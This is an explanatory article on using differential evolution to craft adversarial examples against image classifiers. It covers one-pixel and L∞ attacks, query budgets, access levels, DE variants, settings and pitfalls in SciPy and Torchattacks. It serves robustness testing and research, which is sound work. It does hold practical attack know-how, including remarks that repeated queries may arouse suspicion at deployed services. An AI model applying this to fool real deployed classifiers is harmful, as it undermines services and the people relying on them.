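# Differential evolution as a derivative-free optimiser for adversarial attacks on vision models

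## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and what an attacker can see

Differential evolution (DE) is a numerical optimisation method from the 1990s. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes new ones by adding scaled differences between existing members, and replaces an old candidate when a new one scores better. It does not need a gradient, the vector of slopes that most attack methods in deep learning rely on. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) used DE to make image classifiers err by changing one pixel of a picture. Researchers have since used DE and related methods to test how robust vision models are.

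The result of any such test depends on the optimiser as well as the model. If the search finds a slightly altered image that the model misclassifies, the model has a weakness. If it finds nothing, either the model is robust or the search was too weak. Telling these apart depends on what the attacker could change and see, and how many attempts they had.

### Classifiers and their inputs

An image classifier is a function $h$ that maps an image, represented as a vector $x$ of $n$ pixel values, to class probabilities. For $K$ classes, $h(x)$ is a list of $K$ non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and the predicted class is the one with the largest number.

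Most of the images come from two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) describes 60,000 colour images in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, with 10,000 reserved for testing. Each image measures 32×32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so the classifier receives 32×32×3 = 3,072 numbers. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) documents the annual competition built around ImageNet. The competition's dataset, ImageNet-1k, has 1,000 classes and over a million training images. Its test labels are not public, so researchers usually evaluate on the 50,000 validation images, as *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) explains. The photographs vary in size, so researchers resize them to fit the network, commonly to 224×224 pixels. With three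 colour values per pixel, that gives 150,528 numbers, 49 times as many as for a CIFAR-10 image.

### Adversarial examples as an optimisation problem

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model misclassifies it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the idea to theoretical work from 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004. Modern work began in 2013, when two groups independently used gradients to construct such inputs. One group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and showed that deep image classifiers are vulnerable. For every network and image they tried, they found a barely visible change that altered the prediction.

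Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel value in its valid range. Much later work turns this around: it fixes the size of the change in advance and optimises the model's output. With $\delta$ for the change, $c$ for the true class and $\varepsilon$ for the limit, an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class, solves

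$$\min_{\delta}\; h_c(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon .$$

A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong class $t$ and solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; h_t(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon .$$

In both cases $x+\delta$ must remain a valid image. The quantity that the search improves is the fitness, here a class probability.

An attack can improve its fitness without changing the prediction. If the true class's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.30 and the remaining 0.70 is spread evenly over hundreds of other labels, the fitness has improved a great deal but the true class still ranks first. Some attacks therefore optimise a margin instead. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026) uses the highest score of any wrong class minus the score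 of the true class, which turns positive exactly when the label changes.

Targeted attacks are harder because, on ImageNet, an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 999 wrong classes and a targeted attack with only one. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that on one dataset, VegSeed, targeted attacks needed on average 3.8 times the mean squared change of untargeted ones at a resolution of 64, and about 2.3 times at a resolution of 400. For both kinds of attack, the change needed shrank by more than a factor of ten as the images grew.

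An attacker needs an optimiser because errors lie close to an image but in few directions, so random changes of the same size almost never cause one. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023), more than 93% of ImageNet images had an adversarial example in which no pixel value moved by more than a tenth of its range. However, 2,000 random changes drawn from a ball ten times as wide as the adversarial change produced even one error in at most 2.5% of images.

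### Two ways to limit the change

The limit $\varepsilon$ stands in for the requirement that a person should still see the same picture, which a program cannot check directly. The choice of how to measure the change matters as much as the number. An L0 limit caps how many pixels may change and leaves the size of each change free. An L∞ limit caps how far any single pixel value may move and lets all of them move. Take a toy image of four grey pixels on the 0–255 scale:

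| | Pixel values | Pixels changed (L0) | Largest change (L∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 120, 130, 200 | – | – |
| Version A | 100, 120, 255, 200 | 1 | 125 |
| Version B | 103, 117, 133, 197 | 4 | 3 |

Version A satisfies a one-pixel limit but breaks an L∞ limit of 10, and Version B does the opposite. The attacks discussed here count whole pixels, so a one-pixel change to a colour image may alter three numbers. Papers also use different scales for pixel values. An L∞ limit of 0.05 on values between 0 and 1 equals a limit of 12.75 on values between 0 and 255.

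Other measures include the Euclidean distance (L2), which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Kotyan and Vargas (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, argue against relying on it because it does not control where the image changes. They construct an image that a person can no longer recognise, although its L2 distance from the original is only 356. Changing a single pixel from black to white produces a larger distance, about 442.

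The limit affects a derivative-free search mainly by setting the length of the candidate, the vector that encodes one possible image change. Under an L0 limit of one pixel, a candidate needs five numbers, two for the position and three for the colour, and each further pixel adds five more. Under an L∞ limit, every pixel value is a variable, so a candidate has 3,072 numbers on CIFAR-10 and 150,528 on a typical ImageNet network.

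### Three levels of access

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's weights, so the optimiser can compute the exact gradient of any class probability with respect to all pixel values in one backward pass. It can then move the whole image in the direction that most increases the model's error. NIST notes that white-box access is a strong assumption, used mainly to test systems against a worst-case adversary.

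With score-based access, the attacker submits images and receives the class probabilities but not the gradients. DE needs little more than a way to rank candidates, and the probabilities provide one even when no candidate has fooled the model. For example, a change that lowers the true class's probability from 0.90 to 0.85 ranks above one that leaves it at 0.90.

Label-only access removes the ranking too. Two candidates that both leave the prediction at "cat" are tied, even if one is closer to the boundary, so a search that starts from the original image has nothing to guide it. Label-only attacks therefore usually start from an image that already has the desired wrong label and reduce its distance from the original, as *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) describes in its survey of 164 attacks.

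Deployed services often fall between the last two levels. Google's Cloud Vision draws on tens of thousands of labels and is unlikely to return a score for each, while Clarifai's models return scores for at most 200 classes. Suya and colleagues found only one published attack designed for such truncated output, even though they consider it the most likely situation for an attack on a real service. That attack appears in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018), which also reports a targeted attack on Cloud Vision. Truncation hinders targeted attacks more than untargeted ones. An untargeted attack needs only the probability of the true class, which stays at the top of the list until the attack succeeds. A targeted attack starts with a class whose probability may be too small to appear on the list.

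Extra feedback does not always help an attacker. Suya and colleagues adapted a strong score-based method to services that return one label and its confidence, and allowed it 100,000 queries per targeted attack. A method that used only the label mostly outperformed it.

### Queries and success rates

A query is one evaluation of the attacked model on one image. Outside the laboratory, services limit the rate of queries and charge fees, and a long run of near-identical images may arouse suspicion. Most studies therefore set a budget, a maximum number of queries per image, and report the success rate, the share of attacked images for which the search found a misclassification within the limits.

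The success rate of DE varies widely with the limits on the perturbation and the model under attack. Kotyan and Vargas ran DE against one ResNet, a common type of deep network, on 100 CIFAR-10 images. When they raised the L0 limit from one pixel to ten, the success rate rose from 24% to 79%. Raising the L∞ limit from 1 to 10 increased it from 5% to 82%. With one pixel and 10,000 queries per image, Roith and colleagues recorded success rates for DE of 7.1% on InceptionV3 and 11.1% on VGG-16, both ImageNet networks. They also report 15.4% on the older AlexNet, but with a budget of 40,000 queries, so the effect of the model can't be separated from that of the longer search.

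The choice of images can matter more than both. Su and colleagues first reported untargeted one-pixel success rates between 63.5% and 72.9% on three CIFAR-10 networks. They used a version of the test set from the competition site Kaggle, which contains blurred, rotated and otherwise degraded pictures, and included images that the networks already got wrong. On the original test set, with only correctly classified images, the rates fell to between 22.6% and 35.2%. The second experiment also used slightly different networks and a smaller DE budget, so it is impossible to tell how much of the drop was due to the images alone. A sensible default is to discount any success rate that includes images the model misclassified before the attack.

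Query counts can also mislead, because researchers often average them over successful attacks only. On InceptionV3, Roith and colleagues found that a simple search with a single candidate needed an average of 32 queries when it succeeded, against 1,367 for DE. But it succeeded on 4.3% of images, against 7.1% for DE, and its average was low because it solved only the easy cases. Averaged over all images, including those on which the search used up its query budget, the counts were 9,571 for the simple search and 9,378 for DE.

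Roith and colleagues illustrate one successful attack in which altering two pixels changes a picture's label from "cup" to "consommé". The attack counts in full because the label changed, though few people would call the mistake alarming.

A success rate is also only a lower bound on the model's weakness, because a stronger search may find errors that a weaker one missed. Roith and colleagues collect results on a handwritten-digit network that had been hardened against attack. Under the same L∞ limit, one black-box method left it with 91.5% accuracy and another with 88.3%. Differences in search effort can also distort comparisons between attacks. Suya and colleagues overturned one published claim that a newer method was better by giving the older one the same resources.

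### Derivative-free optimisation

Derivative-free optimisation uses only the values of a function, never its gradient. *On Complexity of Model-Based Derivative-Free Methods* (Chaudhry and Scheinberg, 2025) relates it to what other fields call zeroth-order or black-box optimisation, and notes its long use in engineering, where the function is often the output of a simulation that nobody can differentiate. An attacker with score-based access to a classifier is in a similar position, able to see the model's output scores but not its gradients.

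The most direct approach is to estimate the missing gradient by finite differences, evaluating the function once at the current point and once more after a small step along each coordinate. By Chaudhry and Scheinberg's count, this takes $n+1$ evaluations for $n$ variables. For an attack that may change every pixel, one gradient takes 3,073 queries on CIFAR-10 and 150,529 on ImageNet. A limit of 10,000 queries would allow three steps on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet. Practical attacks of this type therefore use rougher estimates from a few random directions.

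Other derivative-free methods fit a simple local model, such as a quadratic, to past function values and minimise that model. *A Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization Algorithm for Partially Separable Problems* (2025) puts evolutionary algorithms in a separate class and names CMA-ES as a notable example. CMA-ES samples candidates from a normal distribution and adapts the distribution's covariance matrix to favour directions that have produced better candidates. DE is also an evolutionary algorithm, but it doesn't fit a distribution or estimate gradients. It calculates its steps from the differences between its current candidates, and it keeps a new candidate if that candidate improves on the one existing candidate it is compared with.

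According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, larger images have adversarial examples closer to the original, but Roith and colleagues point out that the many variables make any search without gradients harder. An L0 limit avoids part of this difficulty. A one-pixel candidate has five numbers whatever the image size, although the number of possible positions grows from 1,024 on CIFAR-10 to 50,176 on a 224×224 image.

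## How differential evolution works, step by step

Storn and Price introduced DE in *Differential Evolution* (1995), a technical report from the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley. Most later work starts from the form of the algorithm in Storn and Price (1997), a journal article with the same main title. They wanted a method with few settings for functions with many local minima and no usable gradient. They also wanted evaluations to run in parallel, because a single evaluation in circuit design could take minutes or hours.

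DE scales its own steps as it searches, an idea taken from an older method by Nelder and Mead. That method moves a cluster of D+1 points through a D-dimensional space and derives its steps from their positions. Storn and Price found it too weak for functions with many minima, but they kept the principle. Traditional evolution strategies instead drew their random steps from a probability distribution chosen beforehand.

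### One generation

DE keeps NP candidates, each a vector of D numbers. For a change to one colour pixel, D is 5. The search starts from random candidates, which should cover the whole permitted range. In each generation, every candidate $x_i$ is the parent once and is compared with one challenger.

To build the challenger, the algorithm picks three other candidates at random, all different, and adds the scaled difference between two of them to the third:

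$$v_i = x_{r_1} + F\,(x_{r_2} - x_{r_3})$$

This step is mutation, and $v_i$ is the mutant. Crossover then mixes the mutant with the parent to make a trial candidate $u_i$. For each coordinate $j$, the algorithm draws a random number between 0 and 1 and compares it with the crossover rate:

$$u_{i,j} = \begin{cases} v_{i,j} & \text{if } \mathrm{rand}_j \le CR \ \text{ or } \ j = j_{\text{rand}} \\ x_{i,j} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

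For every trial, the algorithm redraws the index $j_{\text{rand}}$ and always takes that coordinate from the mutant. Without this rule, a five-number trial at CR = 0.1 would be identical to its parent 59% of the time, and the query would give the search no new information.

Selection compares the trial only with its parent. If the trial has better fitness, it replaces the parent in the next generation. Otherwise the parent stays, so the best fitness in the population never gets worse.

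```
draw NP random candidates within the bounds
query the model on each of them
for each generation:
    for each candidate x_i:
        pick r1, r2, r3, different from each other and from i
        v = x_r1 + F * (x_r2 - x_r3)
        repair coordinates of v that lie outside the bounds
        pick one coordinate j_rand
        for each coordinate j:
            u_j = v_j if rand() <= CR or j == j_rand else x_ij
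        query the model on u
    replace every x_i whose trial scored better
```

A run of G generations uses NP queries for the starting population and NP × G queries after that. With 50 candidates, a limit of 10,000 queries allows 199 generations.

The 1995 report used a different crossover, which copies one unbroken block of coordinates from the mutant. This is now called exponential crossover, and the coordinate-by-coordinate version is called binomial crossover. Kononova, Caraffini and Bäck (2020), in *Differential evolution outside the box*, point out that CR means different things in the two methods. With binomial crossover at CR = 0.9, a candidate with 3,072 coordinates takes about 2,765 from the mutant. Exponential crossover at the same setting takes about 10, because the block has a 10% chance of ending after each coordinate.

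### One update by hand

Suppose an untargeted attack may change one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image, so each candidate holds a position and a colour. F and CR are both 0.5, and the randomly chosen index $j_{\text{rand}}$ is that of the y-coordinate.

| | x | y | R | G | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_{r_1}$ | 10 | 12 | 200 | 40 | 90 |
| $x_{r_2}$ | 20 | 8 | 250 | 10 | 30 |
| $x_{r_3}$ | 14 | 16 | 150 | 90 | 130 |
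| Difference $x_{r_2}-x_{r_3}$ | 6 | −8 | 100 | −80 | −100 |
| Half the difference | 3 | −4 | 50 | −40 | −50 |
| Mutant | 13 | 8 | 250 | 0 | 40 |
| Parent | 25 | 5 | 90 | 180 | 60 |
| Random draw | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Trial | 13 | 8 | 250 | 0 | 60 |

The draws for x, R and G are below 0.5, so these values come from the mutant. The draw for y is too high, but y also comes from the mutant because it is the guaranteed coordinate. Only the blue value comes from the parent.

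The attack now applies the trial's pixel to the image and queries the model. In an invented example, the model gives the true class a probability of 0.81 with the parent's pixel and 0.64 with the trial's. Because the attack minimises this probability, the trial replaces the parent, even though the model still classifies the image correctly. If the trial had scored 0.86, the parent would have stayed. The scores of the other three candidates don't affect this choice, so the trial would replace the parent even if one of them, $x_{r_1}$, had already lowered the probability to 0.50.

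Crossover can also separate values that belong together, such as a pixel's x and y. With a different guaranteed coordinate, the trial would have combined the mutant's x with the parent's y and changed the pixel at (13, 5), which is neither the mutant's pixel nor the parent's.

### Variants of the mutation step

Storn and Price label variants in the form DE/x/y/z. The x stands for the candidate to which the algorithm adds the difference, y for the number of differences, and z for the type of crossover. The basic algorithm is DE/rand/1/bin: a random starting point, one difference, binomial crossover. The variant best/1 starts from the best candidate found so far instead, and rand-to-best/1 starts from a random candidate and moves part of the way towards the best one:

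$$\text{best/1:}\quad v = x_{\text{best}} + F\,(x_{r_1} - x_{r_2})$$

$$\text{rand-to-best/1:}\quad v = x_{r_1} + F\,(x_{\text{best}} - x_{r_1}) + F\,(x_{r_2} - x_{r_3})$$

If the best candidate in the example were (18, 20, 60, 220, 200), the same difference vector would give these mutants:

| Variant | Mutant |
|---|---|
| rand/1 | (13, 8, 250, 0, 40) |
| best/1 | (21, 16, 110, 180, 150) |
| rand-to-best/1 | (17, 12, 180, 90, 95) |

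With best/1, every mutant in a generation lies near the current best candidate. The search improves quickly if that candidate is close to a good solution, but otherwise wastes queries. With rand/1, the mutants spread around the whole population, so the search is slower but explores more regions. The 1995 report already included a compromise, later called current-to-best or target-to-best, which starts from the parent and moves towards the best candidate.

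*Quantifying the Impact of Boundary Constraint Handling Methods on Differential Evolution* (Boks, Kononova and Wang, 2021) compared 14 mutation schemes on 24 standard test functions in 30 dimensions. On the simplest group of functions, best/1 with binomial crossover quickly came close to many minima but then got stuck in local ones. Target-to-best schemes did best overall, except on a group of functions with many local minima and a recognisable overall shape, where the five leading configurations all used rand/1, rand/2 or related schemes. Nobody knows in advance which group an image classifier's output resembles, so a failed attack with best/1 is weak evidence that no adversarial example exists.

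### The 1997 benchmarks

Storn and Price counted how many function evaluations, the equivalent of queries, each method needed to reach a set value near the known minimum. They first compared DE with two methods based on simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a local minimum. Of the three, only DE solved every function. On Corana's parabola, a four-dimensional bowl full of holes, DE needed 841 evaluations and Adaptive Simulated Annealing needed 3,581, while an annealed version of Nelder and Mead's method failed. The annealed Nelder-Mead method needed fewer evaluations than DE on a plain three-dimensional bowl, 95 compared with 406.

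The second comparison was with two evolutionary algorithms, the Breeder Genetic Algorithm (BGA) and EASY, on functions of up to 100 dimensions. DE needed the fewest evaluations in eight of ten cases. The two exceptions were both on Rastrigin's function.

| Function in 100 dimensions | DE | EASY | BGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griewangk | 31,796 | 77,250 | 361,722 |
| Ackley | 36,801 | 57,628 | 53,860 |
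| Rastrigin | 73,620 | 45,118 | 25,040 |

The comparison has weaknesses. Storn and Price chose DE's settings separately for each function, and took the rivals' figures from publications because they didn't have the source code. They also set CR to 0 or 0.1 in all ten cases. At CR = 0.1, a trial in 100 dimensions takes about 11 numbers from the mutant, and at CR = 0 it takes exactly one. Changing so few coordinates at a time works well when each can be improved independently, as in Rastrigin's function and some others in the set. That independence is less plausible for a pixel, where the most damaging colour probably depends on the position.

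*Experimental Comparisons of Derivative Free Optimization Algorithms* (2010) avoided this problem by omitting crossover, which had brought little benefit in preliminary runs. Without crossover, DE performs equally well however the function is rotated relative to the coordinate axes.

The 1997 tests had at most 100 dimensions, and the largest practical problem Storn and Price knew of had 60 parameters. They wrote that DE's behaviour on much larger problems was unknown. A one-pixel attack optimises five numbers, which is well within the tested range. An attack on every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image has about 30 times as many variables as the largest test.

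### Choosing the population size, F and CR

Storn and Price considered the settings easy to choose. Their rules of thumb were:

- NP between 5 and 10 times the dimension, and never below 4.
- F = 0.5 to begin with. If the population converges too early, increase F or NP. Values below 0.4 or above 1 help only occasionally.
- CR = 0.1 as a first choice, but 0.9 or 1 to see whether a quick solution is possible.

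For one colour pixel, the first rule gives 25 to 50 candidates. For all the pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, it gives 15,360 to 30,720, so a budget of 10,000 queries would run out before the first generation. Storn and Price used 20 or 25 candidates in their own 100-dimensional tests, where the rule gives 500 to 1,000.

Later evidence supports the population sizes they used over the ones they recommended. *An Analysis of Differential Evolution Population Size* (2024) compared 13 population sizes between 10 and 1,000 on 30 test problems, with F = 0.5 and CR = 0.9. Populations of 20 to 30 generally performed best in every dimension from 10 to 100. Only the most complex problems, which combine several functions into one, benefited from 400 or more candidates, and only in 50 and 100 dimensions. Each run had 10,000 evaluations per dimension, or 500,000 in 50 dimensions. An attack limited to 10,000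 queries could run a population of 400 for only 24 generations, so the case for a small population is probably stronger for such attacks.

A second experiment in the same study varied all three settings in 20 dimensions. CR alone accounted for 43.6% of the variation in results, NP for 21.9% and F for 3%. Population size mattered most when CR was low. A paper that reports F and NP but not CR therefore leaves out the setting most likely to have affected its result.

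Recommended values of CR have risen since 1997. *Infeasibility and structural bias in Differential Evolution* (2019) cites a recommendation of 0.8 to 1 for CR and 0.5 to 0.9 for F, and notes that users tend to choose an F of about 0.7. Setting CR to 1 may be a mistake. In *An Evolutionary Algorithm Assisted by an Ensemble of Pareto-Optimal Surrogate Models* (2026), CR = 1 did worse than CR = 0.9 on 24 to 27 of 30 problem instances, depending on F. However, that algorithm relies on crossover to bring in values from the current best solution, which CR = 1 prevents, so the result may not carry over to plain DE. The two settings are also close when each candidate has only five numbers, because about two thirds of trials at CR = 0.9 already equal the mutant.

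Researchers believed that DE tolerates almost any F and CR until studies in the mid-2000s showed otherwise (Tanabe, 2020, *Analyzing Adaptive Parameter Landscapes in Parameter Adaptation Methods for Differential Evolution*). They responded with variants that adjust both during the search. In jDE, each candidate carries its own F and CR, starting at 0.5 and 0.9. Before each trial, jDE redraws each value at random with a 10% probability, and it keeps the new value if the trial succeeds. JADE draws F and CR around two running averages, which start at 0.5 and move a tenth of the way towards the successful values after every generation. SHADE replaces the averages with a short memory of successful settings, typically ten entries, and picks one at random for each trial. L-SHADE also shrinks the population during the search. These variants take time to adapt. After ten generations, the starting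 value of 0.5 still makes up about 35% of JADE's averages.

### Coordinates, bounds and stopping

DE works with real numbers, but a pixel's position is a whole number. Candidates therefore usually hold fractions, which the attack converts only when it builds the image. Torchattacks, a PyTorch library of attacks, lets a CIFAR-10 position run from 0 to 32 and cuts off the fraction, so each of the 32 rows gets an equal share of the range. Rounding to the nearest whole number on a scale from 0 to 31 would give the rows at the edges half as much of the range as the others. The library leaves colours as fractions, so an attack that barely succeeds could fail once the result is saved as an ordinary image file, which stores colours as whole numbers from 0 to 255.

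Converting coordinates to whole pixels also creates ties, because candidates with x = 13.2 and x = 13.8 change the same pixel. Storn and Price's rule keeps the parent unless the trial is strictly better. Tanabe, as well as Kononova and colleagues, describe versions of DE that accept ties, which lets the population drift across flat regions.

Bounds need an addition to the original algorithm. Storn and Price used ranges only to draw the first candidates, and reported as a strength that DE found minima outside them. A red value of 300 does not exist, however. With F = 1 instead of 0.5, the mutant in the worked example would have been (16, 4, 300, −40, −10), and the common repairs would turn its colour into very different ones:

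| Repair | R | G | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip to the nearest bound | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Mirror at the bound | 210 | 40 | 10 |
| Wrap around to the other end | 45 | 215 | 245 |
| Go halfway from the parent to the bound | 172.5 | 90 | 30 |
| Redraw | random | random | random |

Clipping gives pure red, and wrapping gives light blue. Another option, resampling, discards the mutant and picks three new candidates, repeating until the result lies within the bounds. This uses no queries, because the algorithm can check the bounds before querying the model.

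Boks and colleagues tested 13 repair methods with 28 combinations of mutation and crossover. They ranked the methods for each combination on each of five groups of functions, and counted how often each method came first. Resampling came first 38 times, redrawing 9 times, wrapping 7 times and clipping twice. For binomial crossover they recommend resampling, with the halfway repair as a reliable second choice. *The importance of being constrained* (2022), which reviews earlier comparisons, also reports that resampling performed best. But it cites an experiment in 30 dimensions in which clipping and mirroring beat redrawing. The two findings are compatible, because Boks and colleagues' count excludes second places.

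The choice of repair method matters more as candidates get longer. Kononova and colleagues approximate the probability that a candidate of $n$ numbers needs repair as $1-(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the probability that each coordinate leaves its range. For $p$ = 0.001, 0.5% of candidates with five numbers need repair, compared with 95% of those with 3,072. They also ran DE on a 30-dimensional function that returns random values and found that standard settings often produced only out-of-range candidates. They regard this as an upper bound, because real functions are smoother. Boks and colleagues still recorded repair rates of up to 93% on ordinary test functions, even for configurations that performed well, so the repair method can strongly affect where DE searches.

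The last practical choice is when to stop. An attack needs only one misclassification, so continuing after the first wastes queries. SciPy's DE routine, *differential_evolution*, lets the user supply a function that checks for success after each generation. Torchattacks works this way, but it checks only the candidate with the best fitness, so an untargeted attack can miss a success. Suppose one candidate leaves the true class at 0.40 and two wrong classes at 0.35 and 0.25, while another leaves the true class at 0.42 and raises a single wrong class to 0.58. The first has the better fitness because its true-class probability is lower, but the model still classifies it correctly. The second fools the model but is never checked. Optimising the margin between the true class and the most probable wrong class, instead of the true class's probability, would prevent this.

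### Software defaults

Many experiments use an existing routine whose defaults differ from the 1997 algorithm. DeepRobust, a library of attacks and defences, includes a modified copy of SciPy's solver that scores the whole population in one call. This suits neural networks because they process images in batches. The table compares the settings for one colour pixel.

| | Storn and Price (1997) | SciPy | DeepRobust's solver | Torchattacks' one-pixel attack |
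|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant | rand/1/bin | best/1/bin | best/1/bin | left to its solver |
| Candidates | 25–50 | 75 | 75 | 10 |
| F | 0.5 | random, 0.5–1, new each generation | same as SciPy | left to its solver |
| CR | 0.1, or 0.9–1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Starting population | uniform random | Latin hypercube | Latin hypercube | uniform random |
| Most generations | not fixed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
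| Final local search | no | yes | yes | no |

Latin hypercube sampling divides each coordinate's range into as many slices as there are candidates and places one candidate in each slice, which avoids the clusters that random draws can produce. SciPy also updates the best candidate during a generation instead of at its end, so later trials in the same generation can use it. Batch scoring rules this out because every trial must be generated before the model scores any of them.

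For one pixel, SciPy's defaults allow up to 75,075 queries, not counting the final local search. Torchattacks allows 110 by default, plus one per generation for the success check. It uses ten candidates, while Su and colleagues used 400 in the original one-pixel attack, so an image that survives the library's default attack has been tested only very lightly.

The "popsize" parameter is also easy to misread because its meaning differs between libraries. In SciPy it is the number of candidates per coordinate, 15 by default, whereas in Torchattacks it is the approximate total. Someone who wants 400 candidates for a one-pixel attack and passes popsize=400 to SciPy will get 2,000.

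SciPy's default stopping rule can end an attack after one generation. The solver stops when the standard deviation of the population's fitness falls to 1% of its mean, which makes sense when the candidates have gathered around a minimum. But if a model is 99% sure of an image and hardly any single pixel affects it, the standard deviation is below the threshold of 0.0099 from the start. The solver then reports convergence, although a few pixels it hasn't tested may matter. Torchattacks avoids this by setting the absolute tolerance to −1, which makes the condition impossible to meet.

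The final local search in SciPy and DeepRobust uses L-BFGS-B, a gradient-based method that estimates gradients by finite differences when it has no exact ones. An experiment that leaves it on tests DE combined with local search, and the search adds many queries when candidates are long. SciPy's rule for setting population size is a bigger obstacle for long candidates. If an attack may change every pixel value, the default population is 46,080 candidates on CIFAR-10 and about 2.26 million on a 224×224 ImageNet photograph, and each candidate needs a query before the first generation starts.

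## Why a population can search without gradients, and when it cannot

A gradient gives an optimiser a direction to move in, and its size helps set the step length. DE gets both from the differences between its candidates' positions. These differences are large while the population covers the whole permitted range and small once the candidates have clustered, so the steps shrink as the search narrows. The spread of the candidates depends on mutation, which pushes them apart, and selection, which pulls them together.

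### How mutation widens the population

Opara and Arabas (2019), in *Differential Evolution: A Survey of Theoretical Analyses*, set out a result that Zaharie proved in 2001 for the basic rand/1 mutation. In each coordinate, mutation multiplies the population's expected variance by

$$2F^2 + \frac{NP-1}{NP}.$$

The first term comes from the difference vector, to which two candidates each contribute their variance, scaled by $F^2$. The second comes from the candidate to which the algorithm adds that vector. With 400 candidates and F = 0.5, the factor is 0.5 + 0.9975, or about 1.50, so the variance grows by about half in one generation before the model scores any trials.

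Crossover weakens this effect because part of each trial comes from the parent. If $p$ is the probability that a coordinate comes from the mutant, the factor becomes

$$1 + 2pF^2 - \frac{2p}{NP} + \frac{p^2}{NP}.$$

For a one-pixel candidate with five numbers, raising CR from 0.1 to 0.9 increases $p$ from 0.28 to 0.92 and the growth in variance from 14% to 46%.

Setting the factor equal to 1 gives the critical scale factor:

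$$F_{\text{crit}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p/2}{NP}}$$

Below this value the population contracts even without pressure from the fitness function, so it converges too early on every function. For $p$ = 1, the critical value is 0.035 with 400 candidates and 0.22 with 10. Small populations therefore need larger steps. They are also less predictable, because the formula describes an average and a single run with ten candidates can stray far from it.

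In the best/1 variant, every mutant starts from the same candidate, so with $p$ = 1 the factor is only $2F^2$. Setting F = 0.5 halves the variance each generation, and F must exceed 0.71 to prevent contraction. SciPy's default, which draws F between 0.5 and 1, gives an average factor of 1.17.

### How selection narrows and shapes it

Zaharie's calculation stops before selection, whose effect depends on the function. Opara and Arabas report an analysis by Zhang and Sanderson that includes selection for a bowl-shaped function, a large, normally distributed population and CR = 1. Far from the minimum, the side of the bowl is close to a plain slope, and the formulas reduce to simple factors for the change in variance per generation:

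| | Formula | F = 0.5 | F = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After mutation only | $1+2F^2$ | 1.50 | 1.98 |
| After selection, along the slope | $\frac{\pi-1}{\pi}(1+F^2)$ | 0.85 | 1.02 |
| After selection, across the slope | $1+F^2$ | 1.25 | 1.49 |

A candidate's position across the slope has no effect on its fitness. Half the trials win wherever they lie in that direction, so the new variance there is the average of the parents' and the mutants' variances. Along the slope, selection removes the candidates that lie too high, which narrows the population.

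The population therefore stretches in directions that don't change the fitness and contracts in the direction that does. If these factors held for ten generations, the population would become almost seven times as wide across the slope as along it. Researchers call this contour fitting, because the population takes on the shape of the lines of equal fitness. Later difference vectors inherit that shape, so in a long, narrow valley most steps run along the floor instead of into the walls. Opara and Arabas described the effect as well observed but without a theory. Wang, He and colleagues (2021) note in *Influence of Binomial Crossover on Approximation Error of Evolutionary Algorithms* that Opara and Arabas have since derived a model of it.

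Selection also makes the critical scale factor much higher than Zaharie's formula gives. It is 0.683 on a slope and falls to 0.48 near the minimum. The common setting of F = 0.5 lies between these values, and the setting of about 0.7 that many users choose is just above the higher value. Zhang and Sanderson's formulas imply that a population with F = 0.5 would stop on an endless slope after travelling about eight times its initial standard deviation. This is harmless at the start, when the candidates fill the permitted range and eight standard deviations are more than twice its width. Once the population has contracted to a tenth of that width, it can travel only about a quarter of the range.

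Selection cannot narrow the population in a flat region, where all scores are exactly equal. If ties count as wins, every trial replaces its parent and the variance grows by the full 50% per generation until the candidates reach the bounds or a slope. Under Storn and Price's original rule, which requires a strict improvement, no trial wins and the population stays where it is. Selection ignores the size of an improvement, so a barely measurable slope narrows the population as fast as a steep one.

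### Arguments for a population, tested on a classifier

*Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends evolutionary methods partly because they need no gradient. This matters for a pixel's position even with white-box access, because the attack converts positions to whole pixels, so the derivative with respect to position is zero almost everywhere.

DE tends to follow a slope where one exists. Opara and Arabas describe Dasgupta and colleagues' model of one-dimensional DE near a minimum. In the model, a candidate's expected movement resembles gradient descent, with a learning rate that grows with the population's variance, plus a pull towards the population's centre. The resemblance is loose because the model replaces DE's strict selection with a softer rule. The lack of a gradient is no reason to prefer DE to random search, which doesn't need one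 either.

A better reason is that a classifier may have several separate weak spots. Moving the altered pixel by one place can take it from the edge of an object to the background, so the fitness can jump between neighbouring positions. A population can keep candidates in several good regions because each trial competes only with its own parent. The difference between candidates in two regions can also move a candidate from one region to the other. Suppose $x_{r_1}$ and $x_{r_3}$ are close together in one region and $x_{r_2}$ is in another. With F = 1 the mutant lands near $x_{r_2}$, but with F = 0.5 it lands about halfway between the regions, where the fitness may be poor.

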